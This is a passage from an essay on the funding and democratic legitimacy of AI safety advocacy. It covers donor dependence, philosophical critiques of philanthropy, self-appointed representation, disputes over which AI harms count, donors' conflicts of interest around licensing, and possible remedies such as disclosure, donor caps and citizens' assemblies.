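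The opposite worry is that a base that donors build will keep depending on them. Suppose an organizer costs $60,000 a year. Dues cover that only when 1,000 members each give $60, which is ten times what the whole French chapter has reported. Until then, her job depends on the grant, and so do the groups that rely on her. A donor who pays for 16 organizers must therefore keep paying or lose most of them. The organizers may also come to care more about figures that donors like, such as attendance, than about dues.

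The historical cases don't settle this, but they suggest that it matters whether a group can raise money from its own members. The Tea Party's donors paid for a name and a date, and local people then ran and partly funded their own groups. SNCC had no dues to fall back on when its northern donors gave less. PauseAI's federation could follow either pattern. It expects national chapters to raise their own money, which should push them to recruit members. But the British chapter's first appeal brought in only about 5 percent of a year's costs, and even chapters that supported themselves on dues would still license their name from a central organization that depends on grants.

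## Arguments over whether donor-funded advocacy is legitimate

PauseAI wants its chapters to raise their own money, but most AI safety groups don't try to. Whether they should is partly a moral question. Critics can object to even an honest, well-argued campaign on the grounds that the people behind it have no right to so much influence over laws that bind everyone. Political theorists call this a question of legitimacy.

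### Nobody elected the donors

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argued in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale philanthropy is a form of power and that democracies should scrutinize it as they would any other. Customers can abandon a company and voters can remove a politician, but the people affected by a foundation's money can do neither. Donors can also set purposes that bind a foundation long after they die.

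Taxpayers subsidize donors' choices, and the subsidy favors the rich. Until 2026, an American in the top tax bracket saved $370 in taxes by giving $1,000 to a charity, while the roughly nine in ten taxpayers who did not itemize their deductions saved nothing. Congress has since narrowed the gap, but a rich donor still saves about 35 cents on each dollar, against 12 cents for a household in the 12 percent bracket, whose deduction is usually capped at $1,000 or $2,000. This complaint applies to gifts to the Center for AI Safety, which is a charity, but not to gifts to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), because donors can't deduct them.

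Reich would keep foundations because he thinks they can justify their privileges by paying for long, risky experiments that companies find unprofitable and politicians can't finish before the next election. The public can then decide whether to adopt what worked. Early research on AI risk fits this description well, since hardly any government would have paid for it in 2005. But Reich's defense leaves the decision to the public, so it supports Coefficient Giving's research grants much better than it supports spending to elect the officials who will make that decision.

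Emma Saunders-Hastings, also a political theorist, objects to some gifts even when they do good. In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), she starts from the idea that citizens should relate to each other as equals. Donors can undermine this by gaining power over institutions that others depend on, or by deciding what people need instead of letting them judge for themselves. On her view, the control that comes with a gift matters as well as its size. The NAACP, for example, had to avoid annoying the Garland Fund's treasurer. By this standard, Vitalik Buterin's enormous gift to the Future of Life Institute may be less troubling than a small grant that a group has to win again every year.

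Defenders reply that unpopular causes have often needed patrons. The New York silk merchants Arthur and Lewis Tappan paid for much of the early American Anti-Slavery Society, at a time when most white Americans despised abolitionists. A rule against rich backers would have hurt abolitionists far more than slaveholders, who already had power in Congress. But patrons have also paid for terrible causes. Mary Harriman, a railroad magnate's widow, funded the Eugenics Record Office from 1910. Its staff promoted the forced sterilization of people they considered unfit and, like many AI safety advocates, said they were protecting future generations. Patronage can keep a minority's argument alive whether or not the argument is good.

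Another reply is that the AI industry spends heavily too. If safety donors withdrew on principle, their influence would not pass to the public, and Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz would face less opposition. This is a good reason for a donor to keep giving under the present rules, but it doesn't answer Reich, who would object to both sides' spending. Rich donors on both sides can also neglect what voters care about, as the local votes against data centers suggest.

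### Speaking for humanity and for future people

In 2000 *The Economist* asked "Who elected Oxfam?", complaining that charities and protesters who claimed to speak for the world's poor were "unelected, unaccountable and very often unrepresentative". *Who Elected Oxfam?*, by the political theorist Laura Montanaro, treats this as a question with no obvious answer. Martin Luther King Jr. spoke for millions of Black Americans who had never voted for him, and few people now think he had no right to. Montanaro calls such people self-appointed representatives. She judges them by the standards we apply to elected ones, asking whom they speak for, who authorized them and who can hold them to account, but she doesn't assume that representatives must be elected to meet those standards.

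Suppose a group with three donors and ten staff says it speaks for humanity and future generations. Montanaro's ideas suggest five questions about it.

1. **Does it claim to represent anyone?** A researcher who tells a senator that an AI system is dangerous is giving evidence, and the senator can check it. She starts to act as a representative when she says that the public demands a ban.
2. **Do decision-makers accept the claim?** Montanaro thinks representation happens only when the relevant audience receives someone as a representative, as the World Bank received Oxfam in its talks on debt relief. The members of Congress who asked Nate Soares how much time was left were treating him as an expert.
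3. **Are the people affected, and do they lack another voice?** Everyone would be affected by an AI catastrophe. Americans can already vote for the legislators who regulate OpenAI, while Kenyans and people who haven't been born can't. The case for an unelected spokesman is therefore stronger for Kenyans and future people. Montanaro warns that representatives who speak for people whom the system already serves well may make democracy less equal.
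4. **Can those people approve or refuse?** The living can join the group, denounce it or set up a rival. Polls show wide support for slowing AI, but agreeing with a policy doesn't authorize a particular group to negotiate it. Future people can't approve of anything.
5. **Can they punish the group if it serves them badly?** The three donors can close it by withdrawing their money. Volunteers can leave, which matters only if the group needs volunteers. Montanaro fears that a representative's duties will skew toward the donors in this situation and away from the people it claims to speak for.

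The group does poorly on the last two questions. It could do better by giving members a vote, or by dropping the claim to speak for humanity and relying on its evidence. Many AI safety organizations already rely on their evidence without claiming to speak for humanity. A group like Irreplaceable can't do this, because it has called for "the people" to decide the future of AI.

No group or government could pass the last two questions on behalf of future people, though governments make decisions about nuclear waste and public debt that will bind those people. A legislature that refused to listen to anyone unauthorized would hear less about the future. Montanaro's thesis, *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives*, bases the case for unelected representatives on the norm that people whom a decision may affect should have some say in it. People who don't exist yet can't speak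 for themselves, so someone has to guess what they would say.

People alive in 2100 will presumably not want to live under a hostile AI system. It is much less clear that they would prefer a 20-year pause to earlier cures for disease, and philosophers dispute whether people who are never born are harmed by not existing. A 75-year-old with cancer today might reasonably prefer faster AI progress to a pause that mostly protects her grandchildren. A group that speaks for "humanity" on the length of a pause is therefore taking sides between people whose interests differ.

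A mass membership wouldn't automatically make an advocacy group representative, because its members may differ from the public. In 2022 about 140,000 members of Britain's Conservative Party voted in the contest that made Liz Truss prime minister. They were older, whiter and better off than the electorate. They could hold their party to account, but the wider public had no vote. A vote by PauseAI's members would similarly authorize its leaders to speak for PauseAI, but not for the public.

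### Whose harms get attention

A narrow group of funders may also limit the range of problems that people work on. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, made this argument in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They thought the field focused too much on technical fixes and was a "near-monoculture" whose members were too alike. A system might do exactly what its makers intended and still be unsafe for everyone else if the makers were pursuing power or profit. They wanted a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the institutions that build and use it, and did not think technologists alone should decide which harms count.

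In *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* (2023), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described how such a community sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. A student could read about AI risk on a forum, get coaching on how to work on it, win a prize for an essay and publish the next one on the same forum, while the same few funders paid for several of these steps. Members then take their shared assumptions into companies, universities and policy groups.

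That is true of many young fields, and members of this one still disagree despite being close-knit. Campos and Schiff report disputes over whether Anthropic does more good than harm, and whether Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI sped up dangerous progress or merely replaced money OpenAI would have raised elsewhere. Members disagree much less about giving priority to extreme risks, the assumption that Lazar and Nelson wanted to open to debate.

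The sharper charge is that this priority takes help away from people AI is already harming. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Blueprint, made it in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He thought Congress would pay attention to AI only once, so time spent on extinction would leave less time for bias and privacy. A RAND spokesman replied that analysts can and should discuss both.

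Much of this dispute is about who gets to define "safety". *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) says the Blueprint used the word to cover discrimination and independent audits. In November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris also defined AI safety broadly, to include threats to individuals and communities, but *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) criticizes anchoring policy to "safe AI" at all. Others object to the broad definition. Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, told Semafor that it deliberately confuses the survival of civilization with the diversity of the people in AI-generated pictures (*The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*).

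The most detailed evidence for displacement comes from *Whose Safety?* (2026), which Silva wrote with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the papers and overtook research on AI ethics. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11 percent of safety papers, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

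The result on race follows partly from how Silva and Oduro defined their categories. They put each paper in only one, with discrimination under ethics and misuse and loss of control under safety. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would therefore count as ethics, almost regardless of what its author called it. Their counts also show little sign that ethics research shrank. The three ethics conferences accepted 138 papers in 2020 and 459 in 2025. That growth was slightly faster than for all ten conferences together, though one of the ethics conferences did not meet in 2020.

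Their comparison of company policies is harder to dismiss. Most leading developers' safety frameworks set out what the company will do if a model could help build a biological weapon, but not what it will do if a model discriminates. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions, NVIDIA and Cohere. The omission may be partly because discrimination in hiring and lending is already illegal, but critics would also expect it if a small community had decided which harms count as catastrophic.

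In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risk from AI made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Congress has limited time, however, so Venkatasubramanian could still be right about displacement among legislators.

### Donors who might profit from the rules

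Many AI safety donors have stakes in AI companies, which gives critics reason to ask who would gain from the laws their donations promote. This concern was behind Deborah Raji's objection to licensing, a proposal to require companies to get government permission to work on advanced AI. She argued that only a few companies could cope with the licensing regime that some Open Philanthropy grantees favored, so it "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further".

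Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the rules would fall on companies that already had vast resources, and would give an advantage to smaller firms whose systems weren't dangerous enough to need a license. Whether he or Raji is right depends on which developers the law covers. Suppose a license costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, and 40 percent for a startup that takes in $50 million. If every developer needs a license, Raji is right. If the law uses the threshold in California's SB 1047 and covers only models that cost over $100 million to train, the startup pays nothing, as Levine said. But it would lose that protection if it trained a model just above the threshold to compete with the leaders, and the license would then add about 20 percent to its costs in the first year.

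The companies' positions did not fully match their supposed interests. Sam Altman urged Congress to require licenses, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them because they looked like "picking winners". In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described the kind of mixed motives that Raji suspected. He observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they could sell more. Andreessen has used the comparison against AI safety advocates. But the bootleggers' motives don't show that the Baptists were wrong about drinking, and Andreessen himself stands to profit from the light regulation he funds advocacy for.

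Most legislators can't check a technical claim themselves, so they have to judge how far to trust the people making it, and a financial interest is relevant to that judgment. Advocates can fairly say that an argument's truth doesn't depend on who funded it. Moskovitz's investments, for example, have no bearing on whether licensing would reduce the risk of a disaster. Independent checking would make the funder matter less. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend and found that none cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. Ten papers are a very small sample, and Navaie coded them alone, but research that legislators are asked to rely on should be checked more than that.

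### What could be done about it

Each of the usual remedies answers some of these objections and leaves others standing.

**Disclosure** addresses the worry about hidden interests, though it gives nobody else a say in what donors fund. David Skaggs, the former congressional ethics official, wanted full disclosure of who pays for the AI fellows in Congress, and advocacy groups could likewise publish every gift above, say, $100,000. The Supreme Court has limited compulsory disclosure. In 1958 it stopped Alabama from obtaining the NAACP's membership lists, because members whose names came out had lost jobs and faced threats. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state. Groups can still publish large donors' names voluntarily while protecting ordinary members.

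**Donor caps** address Reich's and Saunders-Hastings's worry about power, because a group can refuse a donor it doesn't need. If no donor may give more than 25 percent of a group's income, the group needs at least four donors, and its effective number of donors can't fall below four. Group A in the worked example has three, so it could not comply whatever its budget. A cap would also restrict groups that are trying to build a membership. One with $100,000 in dues and a single large donor could accept only about $33,000 from that donor.

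American tax law already has a mild version of a cap. A public charity usually must show that at least a third of its support comes from the public, and each gift counts toward that third only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support. But a grant from another public charity usually counts in full, so a rich donor's money can reach the group that way. Reich would prefer to replace the charitable deduction with a capped tax credit worth the same to every giver.

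Member votes address Montanaro's questions about authorization and accountability, at least for the members, but they also expose a group to takeover. In 2004, candidates who wanted the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, to support lower immigration ran for its board, and outside activists urged sympathizers to join and vote for them. The candidates lost heavily. A small group such as PauseAI's French chapter, with about 100 paying members, would be much easier to capture. A waiting period before new members can vote would reduce the risk.

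Citizens' assemblies address both the complaint that a narrow group sets the agenda and the problem of unrepresentative members, because organizers choose participants by lot to resemble the population. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalizing abortion, and voters agreed in a 2018 referendum by 66 percent to 34. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies on AI. In its account of a 2023 workshop for AI safety and AI ethics researchers, Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society noted that work on AI safety often leaves out community advocacy groups. An assembly could call these groups as witnesses.

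Someone has to fund a citizens' assembly and choose its experts. If Coefficient Giving paid for one, critics would say that it had bought the result, so a government or a mixed group of funders would be a better sponsor. Governments can still ignore the recommendations. Members of France's 150-person climate assembly, which met in 2019 and 2020, later rated the government's response at about 3 out of 10.

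Assemblies can also consider the interests of future people. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some groups of residents to discuss its long-term plans as if they were living there in 2060, and these groups prioritized harder problems than residents who spoke for themselves. An assembly on AI could try the same exercise, though its participants would still be guessing what people in 2060 will want.
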